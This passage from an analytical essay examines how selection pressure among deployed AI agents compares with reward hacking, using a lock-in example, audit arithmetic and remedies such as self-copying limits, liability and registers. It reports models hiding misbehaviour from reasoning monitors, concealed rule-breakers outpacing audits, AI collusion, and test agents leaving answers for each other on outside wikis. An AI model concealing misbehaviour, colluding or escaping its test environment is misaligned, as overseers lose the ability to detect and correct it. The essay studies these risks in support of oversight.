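- manage companies and lay off thousands of workers for the sake of efficiency

Some of these examples are sinister. Imitating a dead relative could exploit someone's grief, but being funny is usually harmless. In each case, the behaviour helps something to spread.

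The information-centred definition of selfishness excludes little that a successful product could do. Hendrycks tells the history of web browsers as a case of evolution outside biology. Chrome attracted users with features such as tabs and pop-up blocking. Internet Explorer benefited because some websites required it and Microsoft prevented users from removing it. Both browsers spread their own information, and each gained users at the other's expense, so by this definition blocking pop-ups was selfish in the same sense as preventing removal.

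The phrase "at others' expense" doesn't help much. Hendrycks says only that selfish behaviour is *often* at others' expense, and a product that gains customers nearly always does so at its rivals' expense. We could count only harm to the product's users. That would separate the two browsers, but we would then be judging them only by harm to users and could drop the word "selfish".

When survival is the only measure, the clearest failure is behaviour that reduces a product's own spread. An agent that sends customers to a competitor might fail in this way, unless its honesty makes them trust it and stay. Self-sacrifice isn't necessarily a failure, because it can help similar agents spread. Hendrycks gives the example of a worker bee that dies stinging an intruder. The bee is altruistic as an individual but selfish as a carrier of information, because it protects relatives that carry the same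 information.

On this view, almost anything that makes a product successful counts as selfish. The prediction that selection will favour selfish AI is then nearly true by definition, and it gives us no reason to worry. Hendrycks acknowledges part of this when he says he means the spread of information and not anyone's wellbeing. Even if AI systems will be selfish in this sense, it doesn't follow that they will harm us.

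Calling a system selfish in the ordinary sense is a more substantial claim. For AI systems that understand their own situation, Boudry and Friederich suggest a narrow definition, under which a system is selfish to the extent that its own continued existence, and perhaps its reproduction, is among its unconditional goals, whatever its designers want. This excludes funny chatbots, pop-up blockers, and any program too simple to have such goals, however much trouble it causes by being hard to remove. We can use this definition to identify one dangerous kind of agent, but we would still need another way to tell whether a population of simpler agents had gone wrong.

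### Four criteria for one sticky agent

Suppose 1,000 firms each use a customer-service agent. Half use a portable version, which keeps customers' records in an ordinary database. The other half use a sticky version, which keeps the records in its own format because its seller found that this made answers faster. Both versions resolve the same share of complaints.

Each year, 20% of the firms with the portable version drop it, but only 5% of those with the sticky version do, because moving the records takes three months. Firms that drop an agent are equally likely to choose either version next, since they notice the difference only when they try to leave. The sticky version's share rises from 50% to 54% after one year and 72% after ten. It levels off at 80%, when each version loses 40 firms a year and gains 40.

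The faster answers are worth £3,000 a year to each firm with the sticky version, but its seller charges those firms £5,000 a year more than it could if they were free to leave. Whether this counts as a failure depends on which of four possible criteria is used.

| Criterion | Who measures what | Verdict on the sticky agent |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to human welfare | An economist or regulator compares how people fare with and without it | Depends on whose gains and losses count |
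| Loss of human control over reproduction | An auditor checks who authorised each copy and who could stop it | No failure, unless control includes removal |
| Negative covariance between fitness and what people value | An analyst scores every agent for value and counts the copies | Failure on some scores, but only while its share is rising |
| Breach of a stated constraint | Somebody sets a limit and a tester checks each agent against it | Failure, but only after somebody has written the rule |

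Most people ultimately care about harm to human welfare. Each firm with the sticky version is £2,000 a year worse off than it would be with the portable one, but the seller is £5,000 better off, so adding everyone's gains and losses together gives a net benefit of £3,000. Whether there is harm also depends on what we compare against. Both versions might be better for a firm than the call centre it used before, but worse for the people who worked there.

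Measuring welfare can also reveal a problem too late. Suppose the sticky agent works well for five years, then starts giving customers bad advice, and its firm needs three months to get rid of it. The firm was exposed to that danger all along, but measurements of its welfare in the first five years would have shown no harm.

Biologists call an animal feral when humans no longer control its reproduction. By that test the sticky agent isn't feral, because a firm chose every installation. But its share grows mainly because it stays installed, so we should also ask whether firms can remove it. They can, but removing it takes money and time, so a low rate of departure could mean that firms are satisfied or that they are stuck. An auditor could find out which by offering a random hundred firms a free and immediate transfer of their records. If about 20 left within a year instead of the usual five,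 the difficulty of leaving would explain the difference.

This criterion can also raise false alarms. A hosting service may start extra copies of an agent at busy times without anyone approving each one, which is fine as long as somebody can stop it. Conversely, the criterion misses dangerous systems that people copy on purpose, such as an army's AI weapons.

**Negative covariance between fitness and what people value** comes closest to the old test for reward hacking, with fitness in place of the proxy. An analyst must first give each agent a number for its value. If that number is the share of complaints resolved, the two versions are equal and the covariance is zero. If it is the net benefit to the firm, the sticky version scores £2,000 lower. In the first year its relative fitness is 1.075, compared with 0.925 for the portable version, so

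$$\mathrm{Cov}(w, v) = 0.5 \times 0.5 \times (1.075 - 0.925) \times (-2000) = -75.$$

The average benefit to a firm falls by £75 that year, which counts as a failure. If the analyst includes the seller's gain, the change becomes positive and the same market is improving.

The more serious weakness is that covariance detects only ongoing change. When the sticky version levels off at 80%, both versions have the same fitness and the covariance is zero, although 800 firms are now stuck. It would also be zero if the portable version had disappeared, because there would be no differences left for fitness to covary with. This criterion can give an early warning of a failure, but it can't detect one that is already complete.

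**Breach of a stated constraint** is much simpler to check. Suppose a law requires every agent to hand over its records in a common format within 30 days. A tester asks for the records and finds that the sticky version takes 90 days. The tester can check a single agent this way, without surveying the population or waiting for harm to occur.

A constraint covers only what somebody thought to forbid. Reactor engineers can use *fault tree analysis*, which starts from a known failure and works back through the combinations of events that could cause it. This method is more difficult to apply to AI because the possible failures are much harder to list in advance.

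A constraint can also become a proxy. An agent might deliver its records on the thirtieth day, in a file that technically complies with the law but that no other software can use. Firms would find that agent harder to leave than one that complied in good faith, so it would tend to spread. Selection would then have produced ordinary reward hacking, with the 30-day rule as the proxy and freedom to leave as the true objective.

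A stated constraint seems the best of the four criteria for everyday use, because people can use it to tell whether a particular agent failed on a particular day. The other criteria are more useful for deciding which constraints to write. Of these, being able to remove an agent easily should come first, because it lets people correct mistakes about everything else.

### Was the old test any clearer?

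People who favour the selection description can reply that we lose little by giving up the test for reward hacking, because it needs a true objective and people seldom write one down in full. For example, the database program that Zhao and colleagues counted as reward hacking was a debatable case.

Some disagreements are about what a system was meant to do. Hendrycks describes Xiaoice, a Chinese AI service that acts as a digital girlfriend. Suppose a company trains a similar companion, scoring it by how long users talk to it, and lonely users talk for hours and say they feel better. The score has worked if the company wanted to comfort them, but it may have failed badly if the company wanted to help them make friends. The company may never have decided which it wanted, and a user's parents might disagree with both the user and the company.

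The true objective can itself be a mistake. Hendrycks imagines advanced AI arriving in the 1960s, with objectives that reflected the racism and sexism of the time. A system that served those objectives faithfully would not be reward hacking. He also discusses a proposal for handling moral disagreement, a "moral parliament", in which an AI simulates a debate among delegates for different moral theories and follows the outcome. Somebody would still have to allocate the seats. Utilitarians, who want to maximise total wellbeing, might get 40% of them if people thought their theory 40% likely to be true.

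The reply is right that reward hacking never had a precise test in most real cases, but there was someone entitled to decide. A developer who sees the lookup table can say that it isn't what they meant by a compiler, even if they had never thought to exclude it, and we accept that as settling the matter. The sticky agent's market has no person or institution with that standing. We can ask 1,000 firms what they wanted and get many different answers, none of which binds the other firms.

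This makes the market the hardest setting to judge. In a training run, the developer can decide what counts as failure. If agents copied themselves onto stolen computers, almost everyone would call it a failure, and the theft would already be illegal. The sticky agent breaks no law that existed when it spread, and many of its clients may be content with it. A legislature could settle the question by passing the 30-day rule, but it would be choosing a standard, because the market has none of its own.

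### Who is at fault?

Without an agreed failure, blame is also hard to assign. After the compiler run, people could argue about whether the agent, the visible tests or the search program was at fault, but there were few possible causes. In the sticky agent's market, the seller chose the format to make answers faster. Each firm that stayed compared the higher price with three months of disruption and made a sensible choice. The agent works as it did when it was installed, yet the number of firms that can't easily leave has grown every year.

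Hendrycks compares such outcomes to a model by the economist Thomas Schelling, in which communities can become highly segregated even though every resident wants some diversity. Sheth and colleagues expect similar outcomes in open-ended systems, where several agents that don't want to cause harm could reach an equilibrium in which each has to harm others. Someone who tested the agents one at a time would find nothing wrong with any of them.

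Tracing the causes is hard too. To find out why an ordinary system did something, we can change one input and see whether the output changes. Sheth and colleagues explain that this works poorly for an open-ended system because a small change at the start sets off many others, so the second run differs from the first in too many ways to isolate the effect. Causes are even harder to trace in a market, because nobody can rerun ten years of sales with one decision changed.

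Selection does let us attribute the outcome to a trait. The strict version of the Lewontin conditions, which Hendrycks takes from Godfrey-Smith, requires the trait to be part of the reason for leaving more copies, not just correlated with it. In our example, the record format explains why the sticky version gained about 220 firms in ten years, but we can't tell from it which of the roughly 720 firms that now have the sticky version would otherwise have had the portable one.

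So we may know what caused the change without being able to name a culprit or a particular victim. Knowing the cause is enough to justify a rule about record formats, but not to award compensation. The seller is easier to blame once it learns that its clients stay because they can't leave. If it then raises its price, it is exploiting them, even if it chose the format innocently.

Defining safety as risk management gives us another way to assign fault. Sheth and colleagues say that when the stakes are high, the absence of risk management is itself a risk, so we could blame whoever ran a system without watching for trouble, even if nobody could have predicted the specific harm. This works well for a laboratory running one open-ended system. But in a market, every seller might monitor its own product carefully while nobody was responsible for counting how many firms, across all the sellers,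 could no longer leave.

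## What would safety work do differently if the problem is selection?

A developer worried about reward hacking can improve the tests, use evaluators that are harder to fool, and examine a model thoroughly before releasing it. These measures suit a system with one overseer who can change the score. They help less in a market where each seller's product passes its tests while more and more firms can't leave their sellers. Someone worried about selection would ask why firms copy and keep some agents more than others, and try to change those reasons.

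### How far better measures can go

Even a single overseer may never finish patching the measure. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, adapt a result from economics that employees with several tasks shift their effort towards the ones their employer can measure. In their model, an AI agent's work has many qualities, such as speed and security, and the evaluation covers only some of them. The agent divides a fixed amount of effort among these qualities, responding partly to the score and partly to the developer's real aims, which training has instilled to some degree.

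Let $w_i$ be how much the developer values quality $i$, $r_i$ how much the score rewards it, and $\lambda$ the influence of the score, between 0 and 1. The agent behaves as if it gave quality $i$ the weight

$$\tilde{w}_i = \lambda r_i + (1-\lambda)\,w_i,$$

where $r_i$ is zero for any quality that the evaluation leaves out.

Suppose a coding agent divides 100 units of effort between speed and security, which the developer values equally. Each quality equals the square root of the effort spent on it. The score rewards only speed, with $r = w = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.5$. The weights are then 1 for speed and 0.5 for security, so the agent spends 80 units on speed and 20 on security. Total quality is 13.4, while an even split would give the maximum of 14.1. If the developer adds an equally weighted security test, the agent splits its effort evenly.

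That patch works because the job has only two qualities. Wang and Huang argue that real jobs always have more qualities than an evaluation can cover, and that tools make this worse. Each tool adds at least one quality, such as whether the agent used it correctly, and each pair of tools that interact adds another, such as whether the output of one suited the other. If every pair interacts, 10 tools add 55 qualities and 20 tools add 210. A team that can build three checks per tool would cover 55% of the qualities with 10 tools and 29% with 20.

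This is a good reason to expect gaps in any evaluation, but it doesn't establish the paper's stronger claim that hacking grows without bound as agents get more tools. In the paper's model, an agent with no score divides its effort perfectly, because only the developer's aims are left to guide it. If we extend the square-root example to a large number of qualities, the loss is greatest when the evaluation covers a third of them, and it shrinks as coverage falls below that.

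They also deny that one overall evaluator could close the gaps, because a single score gives the agent only one dimension of feedback. But the distortion depends on which qualities affect the score. A single score that rose with every quality exactly as the developer valued it would cause none. In the compiler case, the hidden tests checked combinations of features and still produced one pass rate.

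Wang and Huang recommend wider evaluation, along with training that makes the agent care more about the developer's aims. Before release, a developer would list the qualities that matter, estimate how much people value each one, calculate how strongly each one moves the score, and add monitoring where the two differ most. This is practical for a developer who owns the scoring model and can examine it. In a market, the nearest thing to a score is the sum of many firms' purchases, and nobody can examine that sum to calculate how strongly each quality affects it.

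Tests before release also go out of date. Sheth and colleagues make this point about open-ended systems, whose goals can change as they run, but it also applies to ordinary models that get further training. *Alignment by Socialization* models an agent that learns from experience how often its environment rewards completing a task and how often following a rule. In a simple version, an agent that has seen the rule rewarded in 90 cases out of 100 follows it 90% of the time. Eighty more cases that reward only the task would bring this down to 50%. Learning from more experience is harder to undo, so an agent with ten times as much would need 800 such cases.

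Problems can start well before that point. After 20 of those cases, the first agent follows the rule only 75% of the time, whereas a test at release would have recorded 90%. The paper's experiments with small neural networks don't establish that deployed language models learn in this way, but they give a reason to repeat a test whenever someone retrains a model.

### Changing which agents spread

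The remedies for selection mostly need different people to act.

| Remedy | What it changes | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| Better measures | What a system scores well for | Its developer |
| Evaluators that are harder to fool | How closely the score matches the work | Its developer |
| Tests before release | Whether one model goes on sale | Its developer or a regulator |
| Limits on self-copying | Who can start a new copy | Developers and hosting companies |
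| Lineage records | How quickly people can find agents that share a fault | Everyone who copies or modifies a model |
| Liability | The profit from harmful behaviour | Courts and legislatures |
| Purchasing rules | Which agents keep their customers | Large buyers |
| Agreements between competitors | The gain from dropping a safeguard | Rival firms or states |

Limits on self-copying have the widest support. Boudry and Friederich say that humans must always stay in control of AI reproduction, so that AI systems remain domesticated. They add that humans should follow overarching principles for planning AI development when choosing which systems to copy and which to discard.

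The first part of this advice is specific enough for regulators to check. Boudry and Friederich note that efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons can focus on a few critical steps, such as access to uranium enrichment. An agent that copies itself needs a computer to run on, so regulators might be able to focus in a similar way on companies that rent out computing power.

The second part of the advice is much harder to follow because it asks for more coordination than domestication ever had. Boudry replied to Müller and colleagues that thousands of farmers produced our crops and dog breeds without any central plan. A market of AI buyers has no overarching principles either, unless a government or an agreement supplies them.

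Lineage records would show which agents to check after somebody finds a fault in one of them, though they wouldn't stop anything from spreading. They depend on people being willing to disclose that they have modified a model. Marks hidden in an agent's code could help where nobody keeps records. *What Survives Self-Evolution* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that automatic rewriting often removes such marks, but the paper's own design was still detectable in 62 of 76 rewritten copies.

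Liability reduces the profit a firm makes when its agent breaks a rule. Suppose an agent that sends customers' data to an outside service saves its firm £50 a year and does £200 of harm to those customers. If they recover their losses in one case out of ten, the firm expects to pay £20, so breaking the rule is still profitable. It becomes unprofitable once they recover them in more than one case out of four. Liability has an advantage over audits because an injured customer may notice what an inspector missed, but the customer still has to trace the harm to the agent.

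Boudry and Friederich count liability laws among the pressures that can make a competitive technology safer, but legal pressure can also go too far. They cite analysts who think excessive nuclear regulation held back a technology that could have reduced air pollution and climate change.

Large buyers could refuse agents that break a particular rule, but they would have to do so consistently. In an example from *Alignment by Socialization*, all copies of an agent face the same choice between completing a task and following a rule, and only those that take the rewarded action reproduce. If the environment rewards completing the task in 80% of generations and following the rule in the other 20%, a lineage grows fastest when 80% of its copies complete the task and 20% follow the rule. A lineage in which every copy completes the task dies out the first time the environment rewards following the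 rule.

Buyers who enforce a rule one year in five might therefore end up with a population that follows it about a fifth of the time. The example is harsher than any real market because it assumes that all buyers change their minds at the same time and that a copy that chooses wrong once leaves no descendants. Under milder assumptions, the best mixture can differ.

Agreements between competitors need to be narrow. Airlines compete partly by publishing their safety records, so an agreement that ended competition altogether would also remove a reason to be safe. If every seller of refund agents agreed to keep the confirmation step, they could still compete on price and accuracy, but no longer by offering a quicker agent that skips the step. A seller that secretly dropped the step would gain customers from all the others, so the agreement would need audits.

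### When audits favour concealment

In the earlier population of 10,000 agents, the number of rule-breakers grows by 5% each round and the number of rule-keepers stays the same. An audit that removes a fraction $x$ of the rule-breakers each round cancels their advantage if

$$1.05\,(1-x) = 1,$$

which gives $x \approx 4.8\%$.

Suppose audits do better than this and remove 10% of detectable rule-breakers each round. The number of detectable rule-breakers is then multiplied by $1.05 \times 0.90 = 0.945$ each round, so it shrinks by 5.5%. Another variant breaks the same rule but escapes notice, and hiding lowers its growth factor by 1%. Its number is multiplied by $1.05 \times 0.99 \approx 1.04$, so it still grows by about 4%. The table starts with 90 detectable rule-breakers and 10 concealed ones.

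| Rounds elapsed | Detectable | Concealed | All rule-breakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| 27 | 20 | 28 | 48 |
| 60 | 3 | 102 | 105 |
| 120 | 0 | 1,045 | 1,045 |
| 178 | 0 | 9,880 | 9,880 |

The audits halve the number of rule-breakers over the first 27 rounds. By round 60 there are more rule-breakers than at the start, but the auditors find only about one every three rounds, down from about nine in the first round. Anyone who judged the programme by its own records would think its work was nearly finished.

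The audits are still worth having, because they delay the point at which rule-breakers make up half the population from about 96 rounds to 178. But they also change which variant grows faster. Without audits, hiding slows the concealed variant's growth and brings no benefit, so the open variant grows faster. Once audits remove more than 1% of detectable rule-breakers each round, the concealed variant grows faster. Audits have to remove 4.8% each round to stop the open variant, so any audits strong enough to do that also give the concealed variant an advantage.

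Making the same audit stricter doesn't help, because it never finds the concealed agents. A second, different check would only need to catch about 3.8% of them each round to stop their growth. Their growth would also stop if hiding put them at a disadvantage of about 4.8% instead of 1%.

It may be better still to remove the cost advantage that lets rule-breakers spread in this example. If somebody provided an equally cheap way to do the same work without sending data outside, rule-keepers could grow by 5% too. Concealed rule-breakers would then fall behind by 1% a round, even if no audit ever found one. Someone looking for better detectors could easily miss this remedy, which is the clearest practical benefit of thinking about growth rates.

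Penalties can have the same effect during training, where the problem is ordinary reward hacking. *Alignment by Socialization* describes a 2025 experiment by Baker and colleagues, who penalised models for misbehaviour that was visible in their written reasoning. Under strong enough pressure, the models kept misbehaving but hid it. Wang and Huang also conjecture that beyond some level of capability, agents will work to make their output harder to judge, and improvements in evaluation may then not keep up. They have only a partial argument for this, which they keep separate from their proofs.

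### Hendrycks's proposals

Hendrycks suggests combining several safety measures rather than relying on one. He compares them to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes in different places.

One safeguard is an *artificial conscience*, a separate module that assesses what an agent might do next and blocks unacceptable actions, even when nobody is watching. Hendrycks says it would have to be robust enough to stop the agent from destroying it, and he expects evolutionary pressure to work against any internal constraint. If a conscience slowed an agent's growth by just 1% a round, and equal numbers of agents started with and without one, those without would be twice as numerous after about 70 rounds. Developers who knew how to build a conscience might still need a law or customer demand to keep it in use.

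*Automated inspection* would use neural networks to search other neural networks for hidden harmful functions. Hendrycks worries that networks may remain too complex for people to understand, and that self-deception could also undermine inspection. In the audit example, inspection would be most useful as the second check, because it doesn't rely on behaviour and could succeed with a modest detection rate. But a variant that every inspector missed would keep spreading.

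Hendrycks proposes an AI *Leviathan*, named after Thomas Hobbes's account of the state. A group of cooperating AI systems, together with people who agreed to take part, would restrain any system that tried to dominate the rest. He borrows the mechanism from the anthropologist Christopher Boehm, who argued that humans band together to resist would-be tyrants. Hendrycks thinks a Leviathan may be the best defence against individual selfish AI systems.

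He also sees serious problems with a Leviathan. It would be useless if one system were stronger than all the others combined, and its members might collude against people. To prevent this, he suggests making AI systems depend on humans, perhaps by designing them to function properly only when people are doing well, but he expects selection to undo this dependence eventually. Collusion is a greater danger on his account than on most others, because he argues that AI systems will cooperate more readily with one another than with people, and a Leviathan would give them practice and a common organisation. A Leviathan looks safer if people still choose its members, as in Boudry's suggestion that docile AI systems could help to hunt feral ones.

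For *regulation*, Hendrycks's model is the US aviation regulator, which approves aircraft designs before they enter service and keeps revising its rules. Deaths in US commercial aviation fell by 95% over twenty years. But many of those rules followed crashes, and he thinks AI rules must come before the accidents. He also concedes that governments may use AI dangerously, so he wants them to sign agreements like the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. Approving designs one at a time would not show which designs were spreading, so a regulator concerned with selection would also need figures on the agents in use.

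Hendrycks also recommends not giving AI systems rights for the next several decades. People influence selection partly by switching systems off, and a right not to be switched off would prevent this. The advice follows from the selection description and would make little sense as a remedy for reward hacking. But withholding rights could wrong any system that had interests of its own, so he also advises against building AI systems that can suffer. That would avoid the conflict only if we could tell which systems can suffer.

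### Measuring a population of agents

Choosing among these remedies requires knowing why a trait is spreading. Someone would have to measure at least three things in a deployed population:

- **copy rates:** how many copies of each version people start, and how long those copies run
- **inherited traits:** which version each agent came from, and whether it behaves like its predecessor
- **reasons for replacement:** why a firm dropped one agent and chose another

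Agents' copy rates and traits give the selection term of the Price equation, and comparing agents with their predecessors gives the transmission term. The difference matters because, where rule-breaking spreads mainly by imitation, as in the earlier fine-tuning example, a fine might achieve less than keeping rule-breakers' outputs out of training data. Knowing why firms replace agents would show whether an agent lasts because firms like it, because they can't easily switch, or because its seller got lucky with one contract.

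Different people usually hold these facts. A seller may know how many copies are running, its customers know why they left, and whoever fine-tuned the model knows which model they started from. A shared register could collect this information. Its keepers would have to test a random sample of agents in ordinary use, because the agents that sellers submit for inspection may not be typical.

An accident in 2026 let researchers measure part of this. In June, agents taking a timed test for OpenAI discovered that they could edit some small German wikis from inside their test environments, and they used the wikis to leave one another questions and answers. Independent researchers later published the full record of edits, which shows what each agent could have read before it wrote. *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia, 2026) studies the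 1,201 usernames that wrote on the pages about test questions.

Agents copied what they saw roughly in proportion to how often it appeared. If a page made up a fifth of the recent edits, newcomers chose it about one time in five. The agents made up their own usernames, but built them from only 256 pieces, such as "Scout" and "Helper". When the wording on a page conflicted with the wording in recent edits elsewhere, agents followed the page 72% of the time. A simple model in which newcomers copy pieces of recent names at random, and invent a new piece 7% of the time, reproduces how common each piece became.

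So "Scout" could become fashionable without being better than any other name. A monitor that tracked only the share of each name might have reported selection where there was only copying. De Marzo and colleagues conclude that anyone who writes on the right page early can steer the agents that come later. Protecting the pages that agents read could therefore do more than testing the agents.

The study did not measure fitness or trace which model was behind each username. The test system destroyed each agent's environment after the last question, so the record can't show whether some habits helped agents last. The record also includes no customers, so it can't show why they would replace an agent. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) does include selection, but among 512 simulated users. They choose an AI model and a general attitude for their assistants, and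 less successful users tend to copy more successful ones. The researchers could follow every choice because they had written the rules for how users choose.

A register would also have to be updated often enough to track short-lived agents. On the wikis, the typical username was active for about two hours, while the moderator typically deleted a page about fifteen days after an agent created it. By then, the agents that wrote it were no longer active, and later ones had had two weeks to copy it. Quarterly figures might be enough for customer-service agents that firms keep for years, but a population like this one would disappear before the figures came out.
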